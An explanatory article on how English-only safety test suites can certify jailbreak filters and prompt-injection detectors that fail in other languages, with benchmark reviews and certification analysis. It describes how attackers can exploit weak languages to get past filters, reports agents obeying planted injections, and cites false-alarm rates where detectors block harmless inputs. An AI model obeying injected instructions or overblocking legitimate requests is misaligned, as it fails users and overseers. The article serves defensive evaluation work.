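# Language coverage gaps in the test suites used to certify AI safety defenses

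## How a safety test suite can pass a defense it never tried

A defense is any measure meant to stop an AI system from producing harm or obeying an attacker. A safety test suite is a fixed set of inputs with scoring rules and a pass mark. Developers use such suites to decide whether a defense is ready for release, and buyers and auditors treat the scores as evidence that it works. Many suites contain only English, which leaves a language coverage gap when people use or attack the system in other languages. The defense can then pass without anyone knowing how it handles a message in Arabic or Swahili.

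### The defenses and the attacks

Refusal training changes the model itself, so that the same network that writes its other answers also declines harmful requests. A filter, also called a guardrail, is a separate program or model that screens an AI model's inputs or outputs. Simple filters look for listed words or patterns, while others are models trained to classify text as harmful or harmless. A prompt-injection detector is built like a filter but looks only for instructions meant to take over the AI system. In *PIDS-Bench*, a test suite for such detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) describe the common arrangement, in which the detector sits in front of the model, blocks whatever it classifies as malicious and forwards the rest. They point out that a user can sometimes rephrase a request the model mistakenly refuses, but a mistaken block by the detector is final because the input never reaches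 the model.

Products often combine detection methods. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected attacks from the traffic of a deployed browser agent, an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them for a user. The agent picked out suspicious pages with both a trained classifier and 25 regular expressions (fixed text patterns).

Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who supplies the hostile text and what it is for. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt or holds a conversation that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker wants the system to follow instructions that its designer or its user never gave. The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In the direct kind, the attacker types the instructions as the system's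 own user. In the indirect kind, the attacker controls something the system reads, such as a web page or an email, and plants the instructions there. "Prompt injection" on its own mostly means the indirect kind. However, *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) treats jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection.

### From inputs to a result

The benchmark that Goel and colleagues built for MLCommons, an industry association, is a good example of how a suite tests refusals. The tester sends the system 1,200 prompts across twelve hazard categories. An evaluator, itself a language model, reads each response alongside the original prompt and labels it violating or non-violating. The score is the share of non-violating responses, and the benchmark compares it with reference systems to assign one of five grades. The tester then rewrites the prompts as jailbreaks, repeats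 the procedure with the same evaluator, and reports how far the score fell.

Filters and detectors are easier to score, since they return a decision and the suite only has to compare it with the known label of the input. Three rates come out of such a test:

- The block rate is the share of attacks that the defense stops.
- The attack success rate is the share that get through.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that the defense wrongly blocks.

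The share of attacks caught and the share that get through add up to 100% only if both are based on the same definition of "getting through", and studies sometimes define it differently. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful if the detector lets it pass, regardless of what the model behind the detector then does. Chen and colleagues also ran fifteen models as agents on the attacked pages and checked whether they obeyed the planted instructions. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed, the same model had flagged the page as an attack when asked only to classify it. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist the attack.

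A test suite needs harmless prompts as well as attacks, because attacks alone cannot show how often a defense raises false alarms. One detector that Shire and Kim tested scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, where 1 is perfect. It still blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects.

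These rates describe only the inputs they were measured on. A language slice is the part of a suite in one language, and a suite with only an English slice gives rates only for English. The missing slices are often in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, but German or Japanese can be missing just as easily. Several studies count a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

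### Parts of a defense that no input reaches

In software engineering, a conformance test checks whether a product or system meets a stated requirement. NIST's *Conformance Testing 101* explains that a failed test proves that the product does not conform, but passing every test does not prove that it does, because the product might break the specification "in untested areas". OASIS, a body that develops software standards, describes the same asymmetry in its *GLOSSARY of Conformance Terminology* (2000). NIST's *What is this thing called Conformance?* adds that confidence grows as the set of inputs becomes larger and more varied. Expanding a test suite from one thousand English attacks to ten thousand makes it larger but adds no variety in language.

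In classical conformance testing, a single failure shows that a product does not conform, but a safety suite allows some failures and requires only a pass rate above a threshold. A pass is therefore an estimate that holds only for the kind of attack the suite samples. The requirement can also be at fault, since NIST's guide notes that no conformance test can exist for behavior the specification leaves undefined. For example, "The filter shall block 95% of attacks" does not specify a language. A vendor can read it as a requirement about English and a buyer in Jakarta as a requirement about Indonesian, but an English suite tests only the vendor's reading.

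NIST's scheme has two results, pass and fail. Reporting language coverage requires a third, "not tested". If a filter passes an English test suite, its result is "pass" for English and "not tested" for Turkish. A report that gives only one overall "pass" omits that difference.

How part of a defense goes untested depends on how the defense works. Suppose a filter keeps a separate word list for each language, identifies the language of a message, and loads the matching list. A test suite written only in English loads only the English list, so it would return the same score even if the Turkish list were empty, years out of date, or saved in a character encoding that matches nothing. Engineers can catch this gap by logging which lists the filter loads during a test. The usual measure of code coverage, the share of a program's source code that runs during testing, may not reveal it, because the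 same lines of code can process every list and count as covered once they have processed the English one.

A single learned model handles Turkish and every other language with the same network. The first English input runs all of it, so a coverage tool would report nothing missing. But the tool doesn't measure the model's behavior, which can differ sharply between languages. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) compared a new jailbreak detector with 14 others. The detectors that relied on prompting GPT and Claude models stayed stable across languages. Most of the rest did well in English but significantly worse in low-resource languages, probably because their fine-tuning data contained too little of those languages. An English test suite could have passed detectors from both groups.

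For some defenses, nobody can tell from the design alone whether they will work across languages. The filter in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) compares a message in any language with a fixed English collection of known jailbreaks, using embeddings, which are numerical representations that place sentences of similar meaning close together. Detection carried over to other languages reliably in some settings and degraded in others. Refusal training raises the same difficulty because it also relies on one network that serves every language.

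There is also reason to expect a defense and its test suite to have the same gaps. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) describes building a prompt-injection detector from public data. The project was especially short of multilingual attacks, and some of the available datasets overrepresented English. Developers and testers who draw on the same public data will tend to lack the same languages, so the suite will not test the defense in the languages where it had the least training data.

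### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A filter faces a suite of 1,000 English attacks and catches 970 of them. The pass mark is 95%, so it passes with a block rate of 97%. After release, 60% of the attacks it meets are in English and 40% are in other languages, where it catches only 30%. Its real block rate is

0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 30% = 58.2% + 12% = 70.2%.

Of 1,000 real attacks, 18 of the 600 in English get through, as do 280 of the 400 in other languages. The attack success rate is 29.8%, about ten times the 3% in the test report, even though nothing in the report is false. Of the successful attacks, 94% are in languages the suite left out.

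If the filter blocks 30% of attacks in other languages, its overall block rate falls below the 95% mark once those attacks make up about 3% of the total, far less than 40%. To stay at 95% when they make up 40%, it would have to block 92% of them.

Both invented inputs are rather harsh. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint test by AI safety institutes, found that safety results for both models tested stayed within roughly 10–15% of the English results in every language. That test scored models' responses, not filters' decisions, and it found that safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest of all, especially outside English. Even so, a fall from 97% to 30% should not be taken as typical. As for the share of attacks, about 11% of the injections that Chen and colleagues collected contain no English. That figure may be too low, because the collection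 includes only pages that the agent's own classifier or text patterns had flagged, and those screens would seldom have caught attacks in languages they handle badly.

The English block rate is 97% throughout the table, and the other two numbers vary. The 82% column is based on an assumed gap of 15 percentage points.

| Share of attacks in other languages | Overall block rate if the filter catches 30% of them | Overall block rate if it catches 82% of them |
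|---|---|---|
| 11% | 89.6% | 95.4% |
| 40% | 70.2% | 91.0% |
| 100% | 30.0% | 82.0% |

Only one cell stays above the pass mark, and its average hides the filter's higher miss rate in the other languages, which is 18% of attacks compared with 3% in English. The bottom row matters because attackers can choose their language. Once they learn that a filter is weak in one language, the mix of languages in past traffic is no longer a reliable guide to future attacks.

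An English-only test suite also misses false alarms in other languages. A filter that blocked every Thai message would have a perfect block rate in Thai but be useless to Thai speakers, and the suite would reveal neither fact.

### What the documentation discloses

A pass in English is less misleading when the suite's publisher states that the tests were only in English, as some do. Shire and Kim restrict their benchmark to single-turn English inputs and name multilingual attacks as future work. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection against AI agents, lists among its limitations that all its tasks, planted instructions and judge prompts are in English and that robustness across languages is unknown. Goel and colleagues likewise describe their baseline, AILuminate v1.0, as a test of single-turn interactions in English. Their jailbreak benchmark includes translation into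 low-resource languages as an attack type, but it reports results by hazard and type of attack, with no separate results for each language. With suites like these, the tester need only record every other language as "not tested" and keep that record attached to the score when someone copies it into a product page.

Other documentation never mentions language. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and discarded the 28% that did not concern the safety of language models. Of the remaining papers that studied only English, 50.6% never named the language, while every paper on another language, or on several, did. This figure comes from research papers, so it is only a rough guide to certification suites. Still, when a suite's documentation doesn't name a language, the language is most likely English,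 and the tester has to read the test items to confirm it.

Test suites are hardest to interpret when they list many languages but have very few items in most of them. BrowseSafe++ is a clear example, though to its credit it publishes the counts that show this. The benchmark is marked as containing multilingual cases, and its language table has 80 entries, but in the test portion 46 of those languages have no injections and 19 more have fewer than ten. English appears in 8,350 of the 9,175 injections. The pages look more varied than the injections because the two share no language in about a quarter of all cases, usually with English instructions planted in a page written in another language. The test portion has 82 Hindi pages but only 4 Hindi injections, and 13 Bengali pages but no Bengali injections. A detector could miss every Hindi injection and lose less than 0.05 percentage points from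 its overall block rate.

Chen and colleagues collected attacks from live websites and did not set out to certify anything language by language, so the thin coverage of individual languages is not a flaw in their study. It becomes a problem when someone cites the 80 languages as coverage. Multilingual benchmarks outside safety have the same problem. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), an audit of 51 of them, calls their coverage "wide but thin" and finds that 36% of the languages appear in only one benchmark. To judge a prompt-injection suite's coverage, readers need the number of attacks written in each language, which neither a list of languages nor a count of pages provides.

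## Counting the languages in existing test suites

No published census counts the languages in certification suites. The closest evidence comes from a few reviews that count languages in safety papers and public safety datasets. This evidence is indirect because a vendor's suite may be private, but it shows what material the suite's developers could have used.

### How often English is the only language

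Yong and colleagues surveyed papers from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language technology. They searched abstracts for "safe" and "safety" and recorded which languages each relevant paper studied. If a paper named no language, as was the case for half of the English-only papers, they looked up its datasets. Their yearly counts add up to 218 papers, of which 169, or 77.5%, studied only English.

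| Year | English only | Another language, or several | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

English-only papers outnumbered papers covering other languages by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, which Yong and colleagues describe as a widening gap. But the English-only share barely changed between 2023 and 2024, and the percentages for earlier years come from too few papers to mean much. Research on other languages has grown at about the same rate as research on English, so it hasn't caught up.

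Work on languages other than English is spread thinly. English appears nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Afrikaans appears once, in a paper that covers about 30 languages and so has little room for problems specific to any of them. Alignment and jailbreaking are the subtopics with the widest gaps between English and other languages.

The table behind the review's documentation finding records only whether an English paper mentions English at all. The introduction describes the result as the share of English papers that document the limits of their language coverage, which makes the finding easy to misquote. A paper can mention English without saying that its results may not hold in Korean.

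Yong and colleagues chose ACL because they expected its papers to be more linguistically diverse than those at general machine-learning conferences, so the English share elsewhere may well be higher. Their keyword search also misses papers on topics such as toxic language that never use the word "safety". The labels look sound, since pairs of annotators reached an average kappa of 0.81 (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) on whether a paper included a language other than English.

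They also did a smaller count of developers' system reports, which is more relevant to certification. Among the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, 24 had such a report. Twenty of those models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) in more than one language.

Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, counted datasets instead of papers. They found 144 public text datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024:

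- 113 contain only English (78.5%).
- 10 contain only Chinese.
- 5 contain only one other language: Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean or French.
- 16 contain English and at least one more language.

Of the 144 datasets, 128 (89%) are in a single language. One of the multilingual datasets covers 106 languages through automatic translation from English, while the other 143 datasets together cover 31. Any claim that safety data exists in more than a hundred languages therefore relies on that one dataset.

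The English-only shares of papers (77.5%) and datasets (78.5%) are close, but they aren't fully independent, because many datasets are first published in papers at the same conferences. Both counts end in 2024 and should be cited with that date. Röttger and colleagues also found that 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their items from older datasets. This reuse might prolong the imbalance, because most older datasets are in English and reusing them without translation produces another English dataset.

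### What the multilingual benchmarks cover

Two reviews from 2026 show what work labeled multilingual tends to include. Because they cover only work that already goes beyond English, they can't show how common English-only testing is.

Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, examined 37 benchmarks, of which 27 test safety and 10 test general language ability. Low-resource languages appear in 24 of the 37. They are the main subject of 9 of the 10 ability benchmarks but only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks. Researchers have therefore already shown that they can collect good test data for some low-resource languages that still lack a safety test.

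Mustafa and Wu also scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine aspects of its design. On dialect and code-switching (mixing languages within one message), 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks scored zero, which means they test only the standard written language. Such variation is central to only three benchmarks, two of which were built for Singapore, where people routinely mix English, Malay, Chinese and Tamil. Seven of the 27 do not test for false alarms, and only five measure them systematically.

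These scores are rough. One author assigned them all, and when the second author rescored 12 benchmarks, the two gave identical scores only 51% of the time, though 92% were within one point. Dialect and code-switching was among the aspects they agreed on least. They then tightened the definitions and rescored, but 18 out of 27 is still better read as "most" than as an exact count.

The review also covers DuoGuard, a filter whose underlying model supports 29 languages. Its developers evaluated it in only four, all of them high-resource.

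*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025. Their datasets cover 111 languages. Variants such as Brazilian and European Portuguese are counted as one language because many papers don't specify which they used. Chinese appears most often (22 times), followed by French (19) and Italian (18). Nearly 90% of the datasets include at least one language from the best-resourced of six classes, and under 8% include any from the least-resourced.

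Only 30% of the datasets are explicitly described as containing adversarial examples, meaning inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. Others may contain some too, but someone testing a defense can't assume so. For example, testing a model on a Hindi dataset of openly harmful questions shows whether it refuses them in Hindi, but reveals little about how it handles Hindi jailbreaks.

Krasnodębska and colleagues say they excluded papers on a single language, yet ten of the datasets they count cover only one, so it is unclear what their selection represents. The 78.5% in their 2026 review comes from Röttger and colleagues, so it is an older measurement.

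### Prompt injection involves up to three languages

These reviews deal mainly with harmful content and jailbreaks. Counting is harder for prompt injection, because one test item can involve three languages: those of the attack text, the surrounding document, and the user's task. For example, a user might ask in Indonesian for a summary of a Japanese web page that contains a hidden instruction in English. Even two languages allow eight combinations, and an all-English test set covers only one. The combinations may well differ in difficulty. A detector could catch an English instruction in a Japanese page because the language changes, but miss the same instruction written in Japanese.

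Documentation of language coverage can be confusing, as it is for Meta's CyberSecEval suites. Each prompt-injection item in *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) has a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), an input containing the attack, and a question that a model judge answers to decide whether the attack worked. A footnote in the paper excludes prompts in languages other than English, but one of the paper's 15 attack techniques is to write the input in another language while the system prompt stays in English.

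Both statements make sense if foreign-language input is understood as one of the suite's 15 techniques, not as a setting for testing the others. The suite doesn't repeat the other techniques in Arabic or Hindi, so it can't show whether a defense that resists persuasion in English also resists it in Arabic. Another technique asks the model to output restricted content in a different form, such as a translation. The translation prompts name a foreign language but are written in English, so counting language names in the file would overstate the suite's language coverage.

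The follow-up, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), reused 251 of these items to test Meta's Llama 3 models. It lists among its findings that non-English injections had a "similar" success rate and, in the next line, a "somewhat higher" one for all models. It gives no figure for either finding, so it is weak support for both. Meta also used the suite's indirect injections to test its detector, Prompt Guard, which caught 71.4% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That detection rate covers the whole set, which is mostly English, so it mainly reflects performance on English attacks.

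Meta has since added a multilingual set, but testers have to select it. According to *Prompt Injection*, Meta's instructions for running the benchmark, the multilingual items are in a separate file that testers run with the same program. The program can then break down the results by language, although the instructions don't list the languages. A report that a model "passed CyberSecEval prompt injection" is therefore incomplete unless it names the file.

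The table covers that suite, three benchmarks described earlier, and three public datasets listed in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets*, a guide from the security company HiddenLayer. A dash means that the description used for that row doesn't specify the language of that part.

| Set | Attack text | Surrounding document | User's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 2, default file | English, except for one of 15 techniques | English in the published examples | English in the published examples |
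| CyberSecEval, multilingual file | Several languages, not listed | – | – |
| PIDS-Bench | English | English, as part of the same input | – |
| INFUSE | English | – | English |
| BrowseSafe++ | English in 91% of test injections | Many languages, often not the attack's | – |
| Qualifire benchmark (5,000 rows) | Mostly English | – | – |
| xxz224 attack dataset (3,750 rows) | Mostly English | – | – |
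| yanismiraoui injections (1,000 rows) | Several languages, mainly European | – | – |

The table has only eight rows, chosen because some description of their language was available, so it can't be used to estimate how common English-only injection tests are. It omits three other widely used sets, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and BIPIA, and a tester who relies on one of them should check its items directly. HiddenLayer gives one language label for each dataset as a whole. This is normal for a dataset listing, but a buyer can't tell from it whether "multilingual" refers to the attacks or to the harmless text around them. The multilingual dataset in the list also has no labels separating attacks from harmless inputs, so a tester would have to add them before calculating a block rate or a false-alarm rate.

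### Auditing one language at a time

The total number of items in a dataset described as multilingual is a poor guide to how well it covers any one language. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (August 2026) developed a way to check such descriptions by assessing each language separately. A dataset with Hausa and Swahili gets two records, which can contain opposite conclusions.

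The count covers 25 slices, each covering one language in one resource. Seven are in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French, languages chosen to represent low, medium and high levels of available data. The slices come from 21 named resources, one of which only retested existing prompts, leaving 20 datasets. Each slice is described by the same 31 fields, including how the items were created, who labeled them, whether a native speaker reviewed them, how many there are, which kinds of harm they cover, and whether anyone can download them.

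To fill in each field, they checked the paper's methods section and per-language tables, then the dataset's online description, then the released files. When these disagreed, they trusted the paper on how the data was made and the files on what was available. This led them to correct several records. They had listed one dataset under Hausa based on a plausible secondary description, but the repository's list of languages showed that it had no Hausa. Two datasets that secondary descriptions implied were written by native speakers contained machine translations from English.

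Onuoha and colleagues then graded each slice on six kinds of gap. The table gives their overall grade for each language.

| Kind of gap | What is wrong | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Items presented as native come from translation or a model | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Annotation | Nobody reports how far annotators agreed in this language | Mixed | Severe | Moderate |
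| Access | The data is unreleased, restricted or unlicensed | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Harm coverage | Whole categories of harm are missing | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Reuse | Several datasets contain the same texts | Mild | Severe | Mild |
| Measured quality | One study's own scores differ between languages | Below threshold | Above threshold | No comparison |

### What the slices contained

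The most convincing comparison comes from UbuntuGuard, a benchmark of policy documents and conversations in ten African languages. Its developers used the same English source material, machine translation, and automatic quality score for Hausa and Swahili, with a pass mark of 70. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.30. The Hausa ones scored only 66.37, but the developers released them anyway. The Hausa conversations scored 93.31, which suggests that the problem lies in translating long, structured documents into Hausa rather than in the reliability of the quality score for Hausa. A user who knew only that UbuntuGuard covers ten languages would have no reason to suspect this problem.

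The paper on TukaBench, a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, describes 986 Hausa items, but the release had only 300 when Onuoha and colleagues opened it, because the developers had not yet uploaded two of its components. The page for NaijaOffens, a dataset of offensive posts in several Nigerian languages, including Hausa, advertised 17,150 labeled tweets in total, but the folder meant to hold them did not exist, and the audit found no reported size for the Hausa part. Both datasets have a paper and a web page, so a reader who checks only the citation would not notice the missing data. The audit shows that such data can easily stay in a count, since Onuoha and colleagues state that they dropped NaijaOffens but still include it among their seven Hausa slices.

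Only six of the 25 slices have a published figure for how much human annotators agreed in that language. The audit doesn't count figures that cover a whole multilingual collection, or comparisons between a human and a model judge, which don't measure agreement among humans. Some teams had a good reason not to have several people label each item, since reading abusive text for long periods harms annotators. But as a result, labels are checked least in the languages with few available annotators.

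Coverage of harms was also uneven. Onuoha and colleagues used six categories: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. No Hausa resource, native or translated, covers self-harm, and their table lists none for extremism. In Swahili, self-harm and sexual content appear only in material adapted from English. One well-made Swahili test from an international exercise of AI safety institutes covers fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which fall outside all six categories. Someone could therefore truthfully report that safety testing had been done in Swahili even if it included no questions about self-harm.

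It would be easy to conclude that the less data a language has, the worse its safety datasets are. The audit supports this only in part. Provenance and access do get steadily worse from French to Swahili to Hausa, but other results don't follow that order:

- Annotators agreed best in Hausa, with kappas of 0.66 and 0.75. The lowest figure in the audit, 0.13, is for a Swahili slice whose developers had carefully recruited local fact-checkers. Onuoha and colleagues suspect that its categories, designed for comparing countries, did not match distinctions the annotators would make themselves.
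- Swahili has misinformation data written by native speakers, collected around an election. French has only translated misinformation data.
- Four slices deliberately include code-switching, three in Swahili and one in Hausa. No French slice does.
- One French dataset has 25,000 prompts and no human harm labels, only scores from an automated tool.

Swahili also shows why adding up datasets is risky. It has the most slices of the three languages, but four of its datasets draw on the same pool of tweets, relabeled under different schemes. The largest has 101,014 items, all from three earlier collections. A defense that passes on two of these datasets may have been tested on many of the same texts twice.

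The audit covers only three languages, which can't represent the rest, and Swahili's position is disputed because it counts as low-resource under the common 0.1% threshold for web text. A single annotator graded each slice, and nobody measured how consistent the grading was. Some grades are also hard to follow. Harm coverage is supposed to depend on how many of the six categories lack native data, which is two for both Swahili and French, yet Swahili is graded moderate and French mild. The team found its datasets by following citations, so it has probably missed some. Releases can also change, and TukaBench's missing items may be online by now. The individual facts are more reliable than the grades, and the team has published its completed records so that others can check them.

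### Checking a dataset's language claim

A tester can apply the same approach to a single suite, usually without filling in all 31 fields.

1. **Open the release.** Download the version that the test report names, and note the date. Check that the files exist and find out which ones a default run loads, since the multilingual items may be in a file that nobody ran.

2. **Count the items in each language.** Remove duplicates first, and count attacks and harmless inputs separately. For prompt injection, record the language of the attack, the document and the task. Some publishers give only a total. PolyGuard, for instance, is a collection of 1.91 million training examples in 17 languages with no published count for each. If the files don't allow a count either, the number for that language is unknown.

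3. **Trace who wrote them.** Look in the methods section, because an abstract may describe only the English originals. Note whether people wrote the items in the language, translated them or corrected a machine translation, and whether the items came from an older dataset already in use. Then have a fluent speaker read a random sample. The sample has to be reasonably large. If the speaker reads 20 items and finds nothing wrong, as many as 14% of the slice could still be faulty (at 95% confidence). With 60 items, that falls to about 5%. UbuntuGuard's developers had one native speaker check 20 pairs in each language.

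4. **Compare the results with the claim.** Write one line for each advertised language, giving the number of items claimed, the number found and their origin. Suppose a vendor advertises 12 languages, and the files contain at least 100 attacks in seven of them, fewer than ten in three, and none in two (invented numbers). The two empty languages go down as "not tested", whatever the brochure lists. The three thin ones keep their exact counts, so that nobody mistakes four Hindi attacks for a test of Hindi.

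## Reading the language scope of a certificate or product

Counting a test suite's items requires its files, but buyers often have only a certificate, a benchmark grade or a vendor's list of supported languages. They must work out from the wording which languages the tests covered. The languages tested can differ between two benchmarks with the same name or between two features of one product.

### AILuminate's safety and jailbreak benchmarks

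AILuminate is MLCommons' family of benchmarks for general-purpose chat systems. As of May 2026, MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* listed the safety benchmark in English, French and Chinese, but the jailbreak benchmark only in English. A French safety grade therefore doesn't show how well a system resists jailbreaks in French.

On its main AILuminate page, as of June 2026, MLCommons listed Chinese among its safety languages, but further down described it as in development, along with Hindi, and offered results only for English and French. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* calls the Chinese benchmark "limited". The published total is also too low for three full languages. MLCommons gives over 24,000 safety prompts per language, which would make at least 72,000 for three, but its total for the whole family was 59,624.

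| Language | Safety benchmark, mid-2026 | Jailbreak benchmark, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| English | Available, with public results | Draft version 0.5 |
| French | Available, with public results | Not listed |
| Chinese | Listed, but also called "limited" and "in development" | In development |
| Hindi | In development | In development |
| Tamil, Malay, Korean, Japanese | Early research | Not listed |

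Announced languages have tended to arrive late or only in part. The safety benchmark launched in English, with French and Chinese to follow, according to KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs*. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark in multiple languages in the first quarter of 2026. In June, MLCommons still offered the English draft on its website and listed international coverage under future work. A buyer who sees a later version cited should check which languages that release covers.

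The research on Asian languages may eventually provide better evidence than translated prompts would. MLCommons is developing a pilot set of over 7,000 prompts for local cultures, with native speakers to validate them, and is adapting its hazard categories to each region. But these prompts combine text with images, so they would not by themselves fill the gap in text-only jailbreak testing. Other testers can reuse AILuminate prompts in new languages, as AI safety institutes have done, but that doesn't extend an MLCommons grade to those languages.

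The label on the individual result is the most reliable guide to language scope. On MLCommons' public results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, every score is tagged "En Us", for US English. MLCommons removed the names of all 39 systems, so readers can't use the page to confirm a vendor's claimed jailbreak grade. The vendor would have to supply the test records.

### The Resilience Gap

The jailbreak benchmark's main figure is the Resilience Gap, which Goel and colleagues define as

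Resilience Gap = safe-response rate at baseline − safe-response rate under attack.

MLCommons gives the example of a system that responds safely 80% of the time normally and 60% of the time under attack, a gap of 20 percentage points. All 39 text systems scored lower under attack than at baseline, and 35 dropped at least one grade.

A system can have a small gap and still be unsafe. In an invented example, a system's safe-response rate falls under attack from 95% to 75% in English and from 60% to 45% in Swahili. The gap is 20 points in English and 15 in Swahili, yet 55% of the Swahili attacks succeed, compared with 25% of the English ones. Goel and colleagues suggest that organizations set a maximum acceptable gap for each hazard before release. A limit of 18 points would pass the Swahili result and fail the English one, so a buyer needs to see both rates behind every gap.

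Grades can similarly mislead, because MLCommons sets them relative to a reference system. A system graded "Good" gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference. On the jailbreak results page, the cutoffs for that grade are 7.7% and 23.1%, which implies a reference rate of about 15.4%. If the reference violated twice as often in another language, and MLCommons recalculated the cutoffs for that language, "Good" would include violation rates up to about 46%. Anyone comparing grades across languages therefore needs the cutoffs for each language.

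The judge that scores the responses also makes mistakes. MLCommons reports a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7% for version 0.5, and acknowledges that these error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. A buyer should not use them to correct a score, because they probably come from a more difficult sample. Three systems earned "Very Good" at baseline, which requires fewer than 7.7% of responses to be labeled violating, and they could not have done so if the judge had mislabeled 29.7% of all safe responses. The error rates also describe an English-only benchmark, so they are weak evidence of how well the judge would score Hindi.

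### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Goel and colleagues designed the benchmark to supply evidence under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. In their scheme, an organization that finds a significant gap updates its risk assessment, chooses mitigations and tests again. They also treat limits in the benchmark's scope, such as locales it doesn't cover, as reasons to retest. An organization that follows the scheme and serves Turkish users should therefore list Turkish testing as outstanding after an English test.

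They list seven kinds of record to keep for auditors:

- a manifest of the benchmark version, with its scoring and judge settings
- details of the computer system, down to the driver version
- a log of the prompts and responses
- results and Resilience Gaps for each hazard
- the updated risk assessment
- the chosen mitigations and the reasons for them
- minutes of the management review

None of these has a named field for test language. An auditor could still identify the language by reading the prompts in the log, but requiring it in the manifest would be simpler.

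*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as covering policies, governance structures and management processes across an organization. On its own, then, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing AI risk, but not that a particular filter works in English, let alone Turkish.

### AIUC-1 and its adversarial tests

AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), applies to individual AI agents. Sigman, a manager at the audit firm Schellman, says certification starts with deciding which agents to assess. The rest typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the applicant's policies and safeguards, helps the applicant fix them, and then runs adversarial tests for problems such as prompt injection, data leakage and harmful outputs. Finally, an independent auditor determines whether the agent meets the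 standard.

According to an unofficial summary by Open Cybersecurity, requirement B001 calls for quarterly third-party testing against prompt injection, jailbreaking and data poisoning (tampering with the data a system learns from or relies on). A certificate can therefore be based on several rounds of tests, which may not all have used the same languages.

Sigman's account of the tests doesn't mention languages, but it is an outside description, so the standard may still have language requirements. A buyer should ask the certificate holder for the wording of the testing requirement and the report from the latest round of testing.

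The controls audit is no substitute for that report. BSI, a certification body, audits a company's governance, policies, processes and operational controls for AIUC-1, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The adversarial tests are a separate part of the certification, so passing the audit may not show whether anyone attacked the company's agent in Arabic.

More buyers are likely to come across AIUC-1 as a logo. Companies listed in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR Registry, a directory of security and privacy controls, can now add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their entry (Lagonsin, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*, 2026). In October, AIUC and the US accountants' association AICPA announced a joint assurance certification covering business risk from AI systems (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). In either case, the buyer should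 check the test report, rather than rely on the logo, to see which agent, version and languages were tested.

### A public test plan for AI firewalls

Some testing companies publish their methods in advance. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is a plan for testing commercial filters, written to comply with a standard from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization. Its cover gives the language as English, but this appears to refer to the language of the document, since the plan includes multilingual tests.

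Two of the plan's 32 scenarios explicitly involve other languages. One tests direct prompt injection through "multilingual phrasing, encoding techniques, character substitution, or other obfuscation methods". The other checks for false alarms on harmless prompts that are entirely in other languages or mix scripts. The second scenario is a strength because it would expose a filter that blocked every foreign-language message.

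The attack scenario is harder to interpret because it combines foreign languages with tricks such as encoding, so a good result could come mostly from catching encoded English. The scenarios for indirect injection don't mention other languages. The scenario descriptions also don't name any languages or give the number of items, though SecureIQLab invites readers to contact it for details.

An overall score could easily hide a failure on the multilingual scenario, which is one of 24 that test something other than false alarms. If those 24 had equal weight, a product that scored zero on the multilingual one would lose only about 4% of the group's points. SecureIQLab weights scenarios by risk, so the actual loss would differ.

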